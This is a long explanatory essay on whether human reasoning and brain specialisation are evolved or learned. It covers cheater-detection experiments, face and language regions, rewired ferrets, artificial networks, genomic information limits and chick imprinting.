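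In their first experiment, participants had to enforce a rule that sealed letters need a 20-cent stamp, or a rule about the diseases listed on an immigration form. When the experimenters gave a reason for the rule, 85 to 90 per cent answered correctly, compared with 55 to 60 per cent when they gave none. The second experiment used a rule with almost no content, roughly "to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P". On this rule 61 per cent answered correctly, compared with 19 per cent on a rule about letters and numbers.

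Cosmides replied that all of these permissions were really social contracts. The reason given for the postal rule was that the post office wanted more profit from personal mail, which makes sealing a letter a benefit that people pay for. Even the word "permit" suggests a benefit, since a mother permits her child to have ice cream but does not "permit" the child to be spanked. Richard Griggs and James Cox had tested a permission without an obvious benefit, a rule that anyone wearing blue must be over 20. Only 25 per cent of their participants solved it, unless they had just done the drinking-age problem. Cosmides reports that in her own tests, too, permission rules that contained a "must" but offered no benefit did not produce the effect.

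A minimum age for wearing blue is also an odd rule. Participants may have done badly because they could not see why anyone would make it, rather than because the rule lacked a benefit.

The disagreement matters less for the origins of morality than it may seem. In both theories, people reason about these rules with procedures suited to a particular subject. The theories differ over how broad that subject is and where the procedures come from. Cheng and Holyoak thought people built their procedures from experience, through general learning processes. Cosmides thought the procedures she proposed were innate or came from specialised learning mechanisms, but she wrote that her experiments did not test this.

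### What must be and what is

Fodor and Buller both objected that the experiments compare two different kinds of question. If somebody goes into Boston by taxi, the claim that people who go into Boston take the subway is false. But if a 16-year-old drinks beer, the drinking law is still valid, and the 16-year-old has broken it. Philosophers call rules about what someone must or may do "deontic". Participants given a deontic rule take the obligation for granted and only have to find out who has failed to meet it, while those given a descriptive rule have to test whether the rule is true. People may simply find it easier to enforce a rule than to test a hypothesis, whether or not the rule involves exchange. *A cheater-detection module?* makes a related criticism, noting that people usually fail the descriptive version of the task and solve the "must" version.

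One of the Konstanz experiments shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. It used the rule that hikers who spend the night in an Alpine hut must bring firewood up from the valley. Of the students playing a guard looking for offenders, 89 per cent chose the correct cards, compared with 53 per cent of those playing a visitor trying to work out whether the hut had such a rule. Across four such rules, the averages were 83 and 45 per cent. Gigerenzer and Hug concluded that people must both recognise a rule as a social contract and take the side of someone who could be cheated. But the guard is enforcing a rule while the visitor is testing a hypothesis about one, which is the difference Fodor and Buller had in mind. The experiments with employees and employers avoid this problem because both sides were looking for violations.

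A fairer test would keep the obligation fixed and vary only whether breaking it counts as cheating. *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence* (Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby, 2010) concludes that the mechanism detects people who intend to cheat, and that it does not respond to violations that are accidental or do not benefit the violator, or to situations where cheating would be difficult. A clerk who misfiles a form breaks a rule, as does one who takes a bribe, so the logic of obligation gives people no reason to look harder for the bribe. This is the best answer to Fodor and Buller from experiments with healthy people. It also makes the proposed mechanism more like moral judgment, which usually treats a deliberate wrong as worse than a mistake.

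### Relevance

People might also pay more attention to deliberate fraud because it is more worth knowing about. Sperber defends massive modularity, but in 1995 he, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued that the card task mostly measures how people understand a text. On their account, participants hardly reason about the rule. They choose the cards that seem relevant, and a card is more relevant the more they would learn from it and the less effort it takes to see why. In a story about contracts, the combination of taking something and not paying stands out because everyone already has the idea of a person who does that.

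If this is right, people should succeed when given a suitable story, even if it involves no contract. In one experiment by Sperber, Cara and Girotto, a machine was supposed to print an E on the back of every card with a 6 on the front. It had gone wrong, and someone claimed to have repaired it. More than half of the participants correctly chose the 6 and the card without an E, although the rule described a machine and nobody was at risk of being cheated.

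Sperber and Girotto later went further, arguing in *Does the selection task detect cheater-detection?* that researchers had relied almost entirely on the selection task, which was unsuitable, so the hypothesis that people have a special mechanism for detecting cheaters "has in fact not yet been tested". They do not deny that such a mechanism might exist. But if participants succeed whenever a story makes the right combination stand out, their success with contracts is poor evidence for it.

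### Precautions and patient R.M.

People are also good at spotting violations of precaution rules, such as "If you do a trapeze act, you must use a safety net", even though an acrobat who works without a net cheats nobody. The simplest explanation is that a single ability handles contracts, precautions and perhaps all deontic rules. Cosmides and Tooby instead propose a second specialised mechanism, for managing hazards. A theory that adds a mechanism whenever people are found to be good at something else would be hard to refute, so this second mechanism needs independent evidence.

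Some evidence comes from a man known as R.M., who was 25 when a bicycle accident in 1974 damaged both sides of his brain. The injuries affected the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the front of the temporal lobes. They also cut off both amygdalae, structures involved in emotion, from their main source of input. In *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange in a patient*, Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002) gave him 18 problems about social contracts and 23 about precautions. The two sets had the same logical form and nearly the same average length, and 37 people without brain damage found them equally difficult.

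| | Precautions correct | Social contracts correct |
|---|---|---|
| People without brain damage (average) | 71% | 70% |
| R.M. | 70% | 39% |
| R.B. | 85% | 83% |
| B.G. | 100% | 100% |

R.B. and B.G. had extensive damage that overlapped with R.M.'s, and R.B. had lost more tissue than R.M., but neither had lost the function of both the orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala. The problems R.M. got wrong were not the ones other people found hardest. His intelligence test scores were ordinary (92 for verbal and 102 for non-verbal). His family said that he did not realise when someone was taking advantage of him.

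If one mechanism dealt with all deontic rules, the damage should have affected R.M.'s reasoning on both kinds of problem. The result is therefore awkward for Cheng and Holyoak's theory and for the argument from the logic of "must". It is also awkward for the relevance account, whose defenders would have to explain why relevant cards stood out for R.M. in stories about safety equipment but not in stories about bargains.

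A more general social disability could explain R.M.'s results. He also had difficulty understanding other people's thoughts. He was worse than the comparison patients at noticing when a character in a story had said something tactless, and at recognising which words refer to mental states. Judging whether someone has cheated may require considering what each party wanted and intended, but one can tell that a safety net is missing without considering anyone's thoughts. *Theory of mind broad and narrow*, a brain-imaging study by Ermer, Guerin and colleagues, fits this explanation. It found that reasoning about social exchange engages areas associated with understanding other minds, while reasoning about precautions does not. R.M. may therefore have lost a broader ability that people use to detect cheaters, rather than a mechanism specialised for that task.

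Stone and colleagues acknowledge that the case would be much stronger with a patient who failed problems about precautions but solved those about social contracts. They also point out that a dissociation shows that two abilities are separate in adults, but not how they originated. Brain damage can also take away the ability to read, for example, and nobody thinks that ability evolved.

### Could people simply learn to do it?

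Nearly all the early participants were students in industrial countries, who had spent their lives among shops, contracts and examinations. In *Cross-cultural evidence of cognitive adaptations for social exchange among the Shiwiar*, Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides (2002) gave the task to 21 Shiwiar, aged 16 to about 60, who live by hunting, fishing and gardening in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The researchers used photographs behind small paper doors so that nobody had to read, and they asked about one card at a time.

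The standard contract was that anyone who eats mongongo nuts, described as an aphrodisiac, must have a chest tattoo showing he is married. The switched contract was an offer to lend a motorboat in return for a basket of fish. A third rule merely described pictures of butterflies and flowers.

On both contracts, 86 per cent of the Shiwiar participants wanted to check the person who had accepted the benefit, and between 81 and 86 per cent wanted to check the one who had not met the requirement. These figures are on average within one percentage point of those for the Harvard students. But between 29 and 48 per cent of the time, the Shiwiar also asked to see cards that could not reveal a cheater. Only 33 per cent chose exactly the two right cards on the standard contract and 48 per cent on the switched one, compared with between 67 and 75 per cent at Harvard. On the descriptive rule, 14 per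 cent of the Shiwiar chose exactly the right cards. Random choices would have succeeded about 6 per cent of the time.

Sugiyama and colleagues attribute the extra choices to curiosity. School teaches people to answer only the question on the page, and in ordinary life it can help to know who has been generous as well as who has cheated. They had predicted that culture would affect the irrelevant cards more than the relevant ones, and it did. The explanation is plausible, but the claim that the two groups performed alike depends on which cards one counts. With only 21 people, the strict comparison between the standard contract and the descriptive rule fell just short of statistical significance.

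If people everywhere look for cheaters in the same way, the ability could be innate, or everyone could have had plenty of opportunity to learn it. Cosmides and Tooby (2015), in *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange*, quote Nisa, a !Kung woman from southern Africa, on why she gives no food to a person who never shares any with her. A child who grows up hearing complaints like Nisa's has many chances to learn about cheating. Sugiyama and colleagues answer that skills acquired by general learning tend to vary between cultures, as ways of counting do, and that people handle a completely strange contract as well as a familiar one. But somebody who had learned a general idea of exchange could apply it to strange contracts too, just as a person who has learned to count can count objects she has never seen. To settle the matter, researchers would have to study children as they develop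 and test whether the ability appears before experience could have taught it.

### Language models

Language models are computer systems that learn from very large amounts of text. They have no ancestors who needed to trade, so they offer an unusual check on what learning can achieve. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (2022), Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues gave the card task to several large models. The models did better with realistic rules, such as one requiring skydivers to have parachutes, than with arbitrary ones. A later version by Lampinen and colleagues (2024) compared models directly with people and again found that content affected both. Those models are now several generations old, but their scores matter less here than the effect of the rule's subject.

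A learner with no innate knowledge of exchange can therefore learn to reason better about realistic rules than about arbitrary ones. This makes the content effect alone weaker evidence for an evolved module. The result counts less against the cheater-detection hypothesis itself, whose predictions are more specific. The parachute rule is a precaution, so success with it does not test cheater detection. A closer comparison would use switched contracts, changes of perspective and accidental violations.

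Even a model that passed all of those tests would have learned from the writing of people who already cared about being cheated. Their stories, laws and complaints contain a lot of information about which violations matter and why. If an evolved mechanism helped produce that concern, a model could learn the resulting pattern from their text without having the mechanism. A young child has much less language to learn from, but she also has direct experience of losing toys and making bargains.

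## Are specialised brain regions innate or learned?

R.M.'s injuries suggested that adults use separate abilities for bargains and for precautions, but did not show whether evolution or experience had separated them. Scans of healthy brains leave the same question open. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood flow and oxygen that accompany nerve cell activity. In most adults it reveals a patch on the underside of the brain, the fusiform face area, that responds much more strongly to faces than to other things. Other patches respond selectively to places, bodies or language. Each lies in roughly the same position across people, which seems to reflect a common genetic plan.

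### The region for written words

People who can read also have a region that responds selectively to print, known as the visual word form area. It too has a standard position, usually in the left hemisphere. But writing is only a little over 5,000 years old, which is too recent for natural selection to have produced a module for it, so this region must have become specialised through learning.

The position of the brain's reading region still needs explaining. Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2022) cite evidence in *Selective responses to faces, scenes, and bodies in the ventral visual pathway* that the connections in a child's brain before she can read predict where the region will later appear. Reading probably recruits a patch that already has suitable links to vision and language. The patch does not depend on eyesight. Makin and Krakauer (2023) note in *Against cortical reorganisation*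 that sighted people who learn Braille activate it when they read with their fingers.

Harvard Medical School's *Face Value* presents brain regions specialised for text as a serious problem for the theory that face recognition is inborn. These regions weaken one argument for the theory, because they show that a specialised response in a standard place does not prove that a region evolved for its present job. But a brain could easily contain both an inherited region for faces and a learned one for words. A specialised response in scans of people making moral judgments would also not prove that the region evolved for that purpose.

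The face area can be called a region under any of three theories, which differ in how much they attribute to inheritance. It might be a prebuilt module, a working face recogniser that would develop even in an animal that never saw a face. It might be a prepared region, with inherited connections or sensitivities that suit it to faces, though it would still have to learn from them. Or the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, might be interchangeable, so that any patch could do any job if it received the right signals.

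### Infants in the scanner

Infants are hard to scan because they move, lose interest and can't follow instructions. *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* reports usable data from 9 of 17 infants aged three to eight months. These nine had regions that responded more strongly to faces than to landscapes, in about the same places as in adults, but the regions responded just as strongly to objects as to faces.

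Kosakowski and her colleagues suspected that better equipment would give a different result. They used a new cradle-shaped head coil, the part of the scanner that picks up the signal. Of the 87 infants they recruited, 52 gave usable data, and the main results come from 26 who lay in the new coil. The infants, aged two to nine months, watched short videos of faces, bodies, objects and scenes. For each infant with enough data, the researchers used part of the recording to find the spots that responded most to faces, then measured how those spots responded in the rest of the recording. This prevents random noise from being mistaken for a preference.

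The face area responded more to faces than to any of the other three categories, and the place and body areas likewise responded most to places and bodies. In four other regions that are selective in adults, the preferences were not statistically significant. When the researchers applied the same analysis to a separate group of infants scanned with an older coil, the face, place and body preferences did not appear reliably, which suggests earlier equipment had missed them.

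Some theorists think that infant cortex starts with preferences only for simple features, such as curves or fine detail, and that faces end up in the face area because they are curvy and people look straight at them. The face area in these infants did not follow that pattern, since it responded more to faces than to the object videos and a swirling background, which contained the most curves. The place area was more puzzling, because it responded about as much to the swirls as to the scenes.

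Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024) later combined scans from both coils in *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*. Even infants aged two to five months had face-selective responses in the fusiform face area and in two regions involved in social understanding. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, which used electrodes on the scalp, reports face responses only after four months, with none in its group of 17 infants aged three to four months. The results may be compatible, since the youngest fMRI group included infants older than four months.

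Studies of older children had suggested that specialised regions develop slowly over childhood, but the infant scans show that these regions can appear without years of practice. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* likewise reports selective responses to scenes before infants can find their own way around. These findings do not establish that the regions are prebuilt modules. As Kosakowski and colleagues point out, a five-month-old has already had hundreds of hours of visual experience, much of it of faces. The face area's specialisation could therefore still be learned, but the learning would have to happen within months.

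### Faces known by touch and sound

In a 2020 study described in MIT News' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind*, N. Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues tested 15 people who reported being blind since birth. Participants lay in a scanner and felt 3D-printed faces, hands, chairs and mazes, which were brought to them in turn on a rotating ring. Touching the faces activated the same brain area as in sighted people, and about as strongly as when sighted people touched them. Sighted participants may have pictured the faces, but the blind participants had never seen one, so they could not have been remembering how faces look.

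The study also tested explanations for the area's position. Signals from the centre of the retina, where the image of a face usually falls, could not explain it in the blind participants, who had no such signals. The area also responded no more to spheres and eggs than to cubes, which is evidence against the explanation that it prefers curved shapes. Its connections were a better guide to its position. The researchers trained a computer model on sighted people to predict where face responses would occur from how each location's activity rose and fell with activity elsewhere in the brain. The model also worked for blind people, and a model trained on blind people worked for sighted people.

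Other groups have used devices that turn images into sound. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022, *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*) taught adults blind from birth to recognise faces by ear, and found that the fusiform gyrus, the fold that contains the face area, responded preferentially to those faces. Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023, *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*) obtained a similar result with schematic faces.

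These studies rule out any theory that requires the face area to learn from sight, but it could still learn in other ways. The participants were adults who had spent their lives among other people and could have touched faces, and those in the sound experiments had practised on faces first.

### Monkeys that grew up without faces

No experiment could keep a child from all contact with faces, but Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) came close with three macaques in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*. Staff wearing welders' masks raised the monkeys by hand, played with them several times a day and gave them toys and furry surrogate companions. The monkeys could hear and smell other monkeys but not see them. They saw no faces apart from limited exposure to pictures during later tests. Four control monkeys grew up with other monkeys.

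By 200 days the control monkeys had a stable set of four or five patches that responded selectively to faces. The deprived monkeys had only weak and inconsistent responses to faces, or none that reached significance, but they did have regions for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places. Their hand-selective territory was larger than the controls', averaging 311 cubic millimetres against 202 in the part of the brain the researchers measured, so the deprivation had not simply made their brains less responsive overall.

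In 19 pictures that showed both faces and hands, the control monkeys looked longer at the faces, while the deprived monkeys looked longer at the hands. Arcaro and colleagues conclude that interest in faces is learned. On their theory, a monkey is born with a map of its visual field across the cortex. The infant learns that faces are rewarding, so it keeps looking straight at them, and the part of the map for the centre of view comes to specialise in them.

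But the deprived monkeys might have been born with a face region that withered from disuse. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found a similar effect of deprivation when they kept one eye of newborn kittens shut for several months. Most of the cells they tested in the visual cortex then responded only to the eye that had stayed open, whereas in ordinary cats many respond to both.

Arcaro and colleagues reply that nobody has found a face-selective region at birth. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* describes repeated scans of four normally raised infant monkeys, two of them from the age of ten days. Their face patches emerged over the first five or six months. At one month, the relevant areas responded more to faces than to scenes but no more to faces than to objects. There seems to have been no face-selective region to lose, although the human infants also appeared to lack one until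 the equipment improved.

The monkey results are strong evidence against a prebuilt face module. Even if a face region had existed at birth and withered, it would have needed experience of faces to survive. The results also give little support to the idea that cortex is interchangeable. Hand responses were strongest deep in a groove of the brain where hand regions normally lie, so they had probably not taken over cortex normally used for faces. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, the monkeys' face regions never became as strong as those of ordinary monkeys, even after exposure to faces.

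The theory about looking is harder to reconcile with the blind participants, whose face areas developed without any central vision. A prepared region would explain both findings. Inherited connections would determine its location, and contact with faces through any sense would make it specialise in them. This guess combines evidence from two species, and nobody has tested it directly.

### Language without a left temporal lobe

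A woman known as EG has been missing her left temporal lobe since birth, probably because of a stroke before or around that time. In most people this lobe contains much of the language network. EG learned it was missing only at 25, when doctors scanned her brain during treatment for depression. In 2016 she wrote to a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about her brain.

*Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language areas* (Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues, 2022) found that her language was normal or better. She got 99 per cent of a grammar test right, scored at the 98th percentile on verbal intelligence, and had learned Russian well enough to dream in it.

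In the scanner she read sentences and strings of pronounceable nonsense such as "fick prell pront". Regions that respond more to the sentences make up the language network. Hers was in the right hemisphere, and it worked much like the left-hemisphere network of 145 comparison participants. Her left frontal lobe was intact but did not respond to language in 2016 or when the researchers repeated the test three years later. It did respond to difficult arithmetic, so the tissue was working.

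EG's case rules out the idea that language can develop only in the left hemisphere. It also suggests that the frontal language area is not an innate module that develops regardless of the rest of the brain, since it seems to need a temporal language area on the same side. One case can't show how large a part chance played. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, complicates this interpretation. Each side of it works mainly with the opposite side of the cortex, but *The cerebellum specializes for language* reports a language-selective region in the right side of EG's cerebellum, even though her left cortex has no language areas. Researchers found the same in a person missing the entire left hemisphere.

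Makin and Krakauer don't think EG's recovery shows that cortex is interchangeable, because the areas she uses for language are in the matching positions of the opposite hemisphere, and in most people those areas already respond to language, though less strongly than the usual ones. Most infants who have a stroke around birth develop lifelong disabilities. If any healthy patch of cortex could do any job, these infants should recover better than they do.

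### Rewired ferrets and human echolocation

Experiments on ferrets give interchangeable cortex better support. Mriganka Sur's group redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into a relay station that normally passes sound to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex therefore developed with visual signals. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, published in 1990, reports that it formed a map of the retina in place of its usual map of sound frequencies. Ten years later Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, described groups of cells there that responded to lines at a particular angle. Such groups are typical of visual cortex. (The "modules" of the title are these clusters of cells, not mental mechanisms.)

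A follow-up experiment tested whether the ferrets could use the rewired auditory cortex. The animals learned to respond differently to lights and sounds. They could still identify a light after the researchers destroyed the normal visual pathway. They lost this ability when the researchers also destroyed the rewired cortex.

Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Thaler, Arnott and Goodale (2011), in *Neural correlates of natural human echolocation in early and late blind echolocation experts*, scanned two such people while they listened to recordings of clicks and echoes. The echoes activated the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, but had no such effect in sighted listeners. Supporters of the universal learning hypothesis, which holds that one general learning process produces nearly all mental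 abilities, regard the ferrets and the echolocators as decisive evidence against evolved modules in the cortex.

### New functions or old capacities?

Makin and Krakauer argue that cases like these reveal capacities a region already had. They say a region's function has really changed only if it receives a new kind of input and carries out a computation it does not normally perform, and both matter to behaviour. The ferrets' auditory cortex received a new input and developed new responses to lines. But the behavioural test showed only that the animals could detect a light, and auditory cortex normally detects signals anyway. The test did not show that the animals could use the new responses to judge angles.

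The primary areas for sight and hearing also have similar circuits. Sur's own group had suggested that such areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". Makin and Krakauer doubt that the experiment shows what would happen if the fibres went to a very different area, such as the prefrontal cortex.

Their best evidence comes from deaf cats. Researchers can temporarily switch off a small area of a cat's brain by cooling it. Cooling one of the higher auditory areas makes a hearing cat worse at locating sounds. In cats deaf from an early age, cooling the same area makes them worse at locating things they see. The area still locates things, but it now uses signals from the eyes. Cooling the primary auditory cortex has no effect on the deaf cats' vision, while cooling a visual area leaves them unable to locate things by sight. So the auditory cortex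 has not become a general replacement for visual cortex.

Makin and Krakauer see the same pattern in blind people. A visual area that responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people responds to the feel of bodies in blind people. Sighted people also have weak responses to touch and sound in some "visual" areas, and blindness may amplify them. One result is harder to explain on this view. Magnetic stimulation over the visual cortex doubled blind people's errors in reading Braille. Makin and Krakauer reply that stimulation spreads to other regions. They also find it suspicious that stimulation disrupted reading more over the visual cortex than over the area for touch. By their standard, the activity in the two echolocators' visual cortex is not decisive either, because activity does not show that a region contributes to the task.

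They also cite children who were born with dense cataracts and gained sight when surgeons removed them, in some cases as late as age 12. The children could see something at once, and a perspective illusion fooled them as it fools other people. If other senses had taken over their visual cortex, they should not have gained sight so easily. However, some light may have passed through the cataracts before surgery and kept the cortex partly visual.

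Whether a brain region has taken on a new job depends largely on how broadly its old job is described. If the old job is "detecting signals" or "locating things", hardly any experiment could reveal a new one. Yet the ferrets' auditory cortex responded to angled lines, which it does not normally do. A general-learning theorist could also accept Makin and Krakauer's account of the ferrets, because if the primary sensory areas apply similar operations to whatever input reaches them, they look rather like general learners.

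The ferret results therefore rule out a primary auditory cortex whose circuits can process only sound, but they leave open specialisation elsewhere, including in the older structures beneath the cortex that deal with fear, hunger and reward. The results from deaf cats rule out a stronger version of the claim that cortex is interchangeable, in which a deprived region can take on any available function. They fit modules in Barrett and Kurzban's broad sense, since each area keeps its function when its input changes.

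### Specialisation in artificial networks

Artificial neural networks have no genes, so researchers can use them to test whether training alone can produce separate systems. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise both faces and objects. Although its design reserved no part for either task, the network developed largely separate pathways for the two. Disabling the units that mattered most for one task impaired that task much more than the other.

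Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, ran an artificial version of the monkey experiment. They removed every picture containing a face from the training set of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. The network's ability to distinguish faces did not decline significantly, and some of its units still responded selectively to faces, though less so than after normal training. General training in vision can therefore produce partial selectivity for faces as a by-product. If an infant responded selectively to faces after seeing very few of them, that alone would not show that the infant had an evolved face module.

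Language models also develop specialised parts. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) compared models' responses to sentences and nonsense, the same comparison researchers had used to locate EG's language network. In 18 models, they found units that responded more to sentences. Switching these units off badly damaged performance on language tasks, but switching off the same number of random units did not. The same method found units specialised for social reasoning in some models but not in others.

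Designers can also encourage specialisation. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025), AlKhamissi and colleagues divided a language model's layers into four modules and used a training curriculum to steer them towards different functions, such as logic and social reasoning. Removing a module then impaired the model most on the corresponding tests. This is closer to a brain region that starts with a bias towards one function and develops it through learning.

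Some networks specialised without such a push, so we cannot infer that systems have separate evolutionary origins just because they are separate. This does not show that infants acquire their face areas in the same way. Dobs and her colleagues chose their network's tasks and trained it by correcting its errors on a very large number of labelled pictures. Infants have no such labels. Arcaro and colleagues propose that infants learn what to look at because they find some things rewarding, which requires something in the infant that makes those things rewarding.

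## Could general learning plus a few innate drives be enough?

According to the general-learning view, evolution gave the human mind little more than innate drives and a powerful ability to learn. People then develop language, reasoning and moral judgment by using that ability for years, in a human body and among other people.

### The universal learning hypothesis

Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and artificial intelligence, gave the view an especially strong form in 2015. He contrasted the universal learning hypothesis, that people learn all their significant mental procedures, with "evolved modularity", the view that much of the machinery of thought is innate and learning mainly adjusts it and supplies it with data. In the discussion of Geoffrey Miller's *The heritability of human values* (2022), an evolutionary psychologist's attack on views like Cannell's, he listed adding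 numbers, forming sentences, walking on two legs, courtship and telling attractive mates from unattractive ones among the procedures people learn.

In Cannell's view, the infant brain starts with innate learning machinery, which changes the connections between nerve cells in response to experience, and a rough architecture that determines which regions connect with which. It also has reward circuits that supply the first likes and dislikes, and simple circuits, mostly in the brainstem, for whatever a newborn must do from birth. Experience can later change even these preferences. Babies start with a crude scale of good and bad tastes, which feedback from digestion and general health gradually revises, and many of them grow up to enjoy coffee and beer.

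Cannell argues that the brain's regular layout need not come from evolved modules, because a region can get its job from its position. The visual cortex handles sight because signals from the eyes arrive there, and the rewired ferrets suggest that another area would do much the same with the same signals. A large region need not require long genetic instructions either. The primary visual cortex has about 200 million neurons, but it largely repeats one pattern, which the genes have to specify only once.

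Many animals can do complicated things almost from birth. A foal walks within hours, while a child takes about a year. Cannell thinks humans have lost many innate skills and replaced them with learned ones, which take longer to acquire but are more flexible.

### How much could a genome specify?

Cannell also argues that most of the mind's complexity must be learned, because the genome holds too little information to specify the brain's connections. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the units of the genetic code. Each has four possibilities and so carries two bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, in total. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Recording a single bit about each synapse would take nearly 17,000 times as much information as the genome holds. Naming the cell each synapse leads to, out of about 100 billion,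 would take about 37 bits per synapse, or more than 600,000 times what the genome holds. Cannell uses rougher figures and gets a factor of a million.

Quintin Pope, who works on AI safety, made a similar argument in the same discussion and met the good objection that a short program can produce far more data than it contains. The instruction "connect every cell to its thousand nearest neighbours" fits on one line, and in a brain of 100 billion cells it specifies 100 trillion connections. The size of the genome limits how complicated the inherited plan can be, measured by the length of its shortest full description, but not how many connections the plan covers.

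The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck". He and his colleagues trained artificial neural networks on tasks such as recognising images, then used a second network to generate their connections. The second network could be orders of magnitude smaller than the list of connections it replaced, yet the networks it generated could perform almost as well as fully trained ones before any training of their own. An animal might inherit a good deal of ability in a similarly compressed form.

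The genome's 750 megabytes have room for a great many innate drives, or modules, even if only a small part of the genome affects the brain's wiring. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, guesses that describing the brain's innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of computer code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. Ten thousand lines of 50 characters each come to half a megabyte, less than a thousandth of the genome.

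The arithmetic does rule out a genome that fixes every synapse separately, but Miller points out that nobody believes in one. He adds, as Cosmides and Tooby observed in the 1980s, that genes can leave out any information the environment will reliably supply. Every child will meet solid objects that fall when dropped, so a mechanism for understanding objects can develop without a complete innate physics. Lungs also need the right mixture of gases to grow properly, but Miller thinks it would be peculiar to say that they learn their structure from the air. The comparison works less well for abilities such as language, because a child who grows up in Osaka learns Japanese instead of English, while unusual air just produces worse lungs.

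### A learning system and a steering system

Byrnes has worked out in more detail how a general learner and innate drives might fit together. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), he divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain and includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the amygdala. Its large-scale wiring is innate, but its detailed settings start out random, and its outputs are useless to the animal at first. The steering system consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and genes specify its circuits. Among other things, it supplies the rewards from which the learning system learns.

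One example is a group of cells in the hypothalamus that responds when an animal is short of food. These cells produce the feeling of hunger and start rewarding the cortex for getting food. They also reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. The animal learns how to find the food.

The steering system can also act on its own, which is useful when a single mistake would be fatal. To a mouse, a dark shape growing larger overhead usually means a bird of prey. Mice appear to have a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes and connects directly to a circuit for running away. Byrnes argues that the visual cortex couldn't detect them for this purpose, because it learns its categories from experience and genes can't specify in advance which of its cells will respond to birds. The steering system therefore needs its own crude sensory processing, which for vision happens in the superior colliculus,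 a structure in the midbrain.

### Could genes make people afraid of death?

Hunger and looming shadows are easy cases because the body can detect them without learning, but it can't detect much of what people care about this way. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner, who developed the argument in discussions with Pope, uses the example of death. Genes could build a detector for cute faces, because the cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places. But a child has to learn what death is, and the cells that come to represent the idea will differ from person to person. Turner therefore argues that genes cannot specify a circuit that activates whenever someone thinks about death and makes her afraid.

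Turner applies the argument to many other thoughts, such as those about one's family or about being unfaithful to a partner. He also denies that genes could specify a circuit that detects when you think someone is scamming you and makes you want to punish them. Such a circuit sounds a lot like the mechanism Cosmides proposed. If Turner is right, an evolved cheater detector would have to develop in a more roundabout way.

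One possible reply is that each concept may form in roughly the same place in everyone, so genes could connect a fear circuit to that place. Turner answers that the functional areas of people born blind develop very differently, yet these people care about others as much as anyone does. Brain scans support him less than he suggests, because the face area is in its usual place even in people who have never seen a face. But locating a region about a centimetre across is much less precise than locating the particular cells that represent one idea. Turner is not certain of his view. He put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at 8 per cent, and later lowered it to 3.

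A later reviewer of the essay objected that Turner had overlooked the order in which brains evolved. Circuits for fear and other bodily states existed long before the cortex. The cortex learns partly by predicting signals from those circuits, so the ideas it forms are linked to them from the start. Merely imagining a dangerous-looking man with a weapon can set off the bodily changes of fear. The reply was that this doesn't show that genes have access to abstract concepts. That seems correct, but such access may not be necessary. If ideas become attached to old circuits during learning, genes can influence what people care about without specifying where in the brain any idea is.

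### How a chick learns whom to follow

Newly hatched chicks have to stay near their mother, but their genes cannot contain a picture of her. They solve this problem by imprinting. During a sensitive period in the first days of life, they learn the features of a conspicuous object and then keep close to it. The object need not be a hen. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* mentions chicks that have imprinted on plastic cylinders and computer displays.

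*Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reviews experiments in which chicks saw either a red box or a blue cylinder, lit from inside and rotating. The researchers later let each chick choose between the two and measured the share of its approach movements that went towards the familiar object. A score of 50 per cent meant no preference, and 100 per cent meant the chick approached only the familiar object. Fifteen minutes of exposure produced a preference that lasted at least two days. After several 50-minute sessions, chicks could tell a lifelike model hen from another with similar plumage.

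Chicks with no visual experience already prefer a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken, to a box covered with scrambled pieces of one, according to *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala*. The arrangement of the head and neck seems to matter most. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* reports that they also like red, which is prominent on a hen's head, and things that move by themselves. These preferences are crude. McCabe notes that the chicks will also approach a stuffed duck, or even a stuffed polecat, a predator.

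The innate preference and the learning depend on different mechanisms. If researchers remove a small part of the forebrain, the IMM, from both sides before training, the chick does not imprint, but it still prefers the hen-like shape, as *Visual Imprinting in Birds* reports. The IMM can also store information unrelated to hens. In one experiment, chicks received electrical pulses there for a total of five hours, at either 1.5 or 4.5 pulses a second. When they later saw flashing lights, they approached the one that matched their pulse rate.

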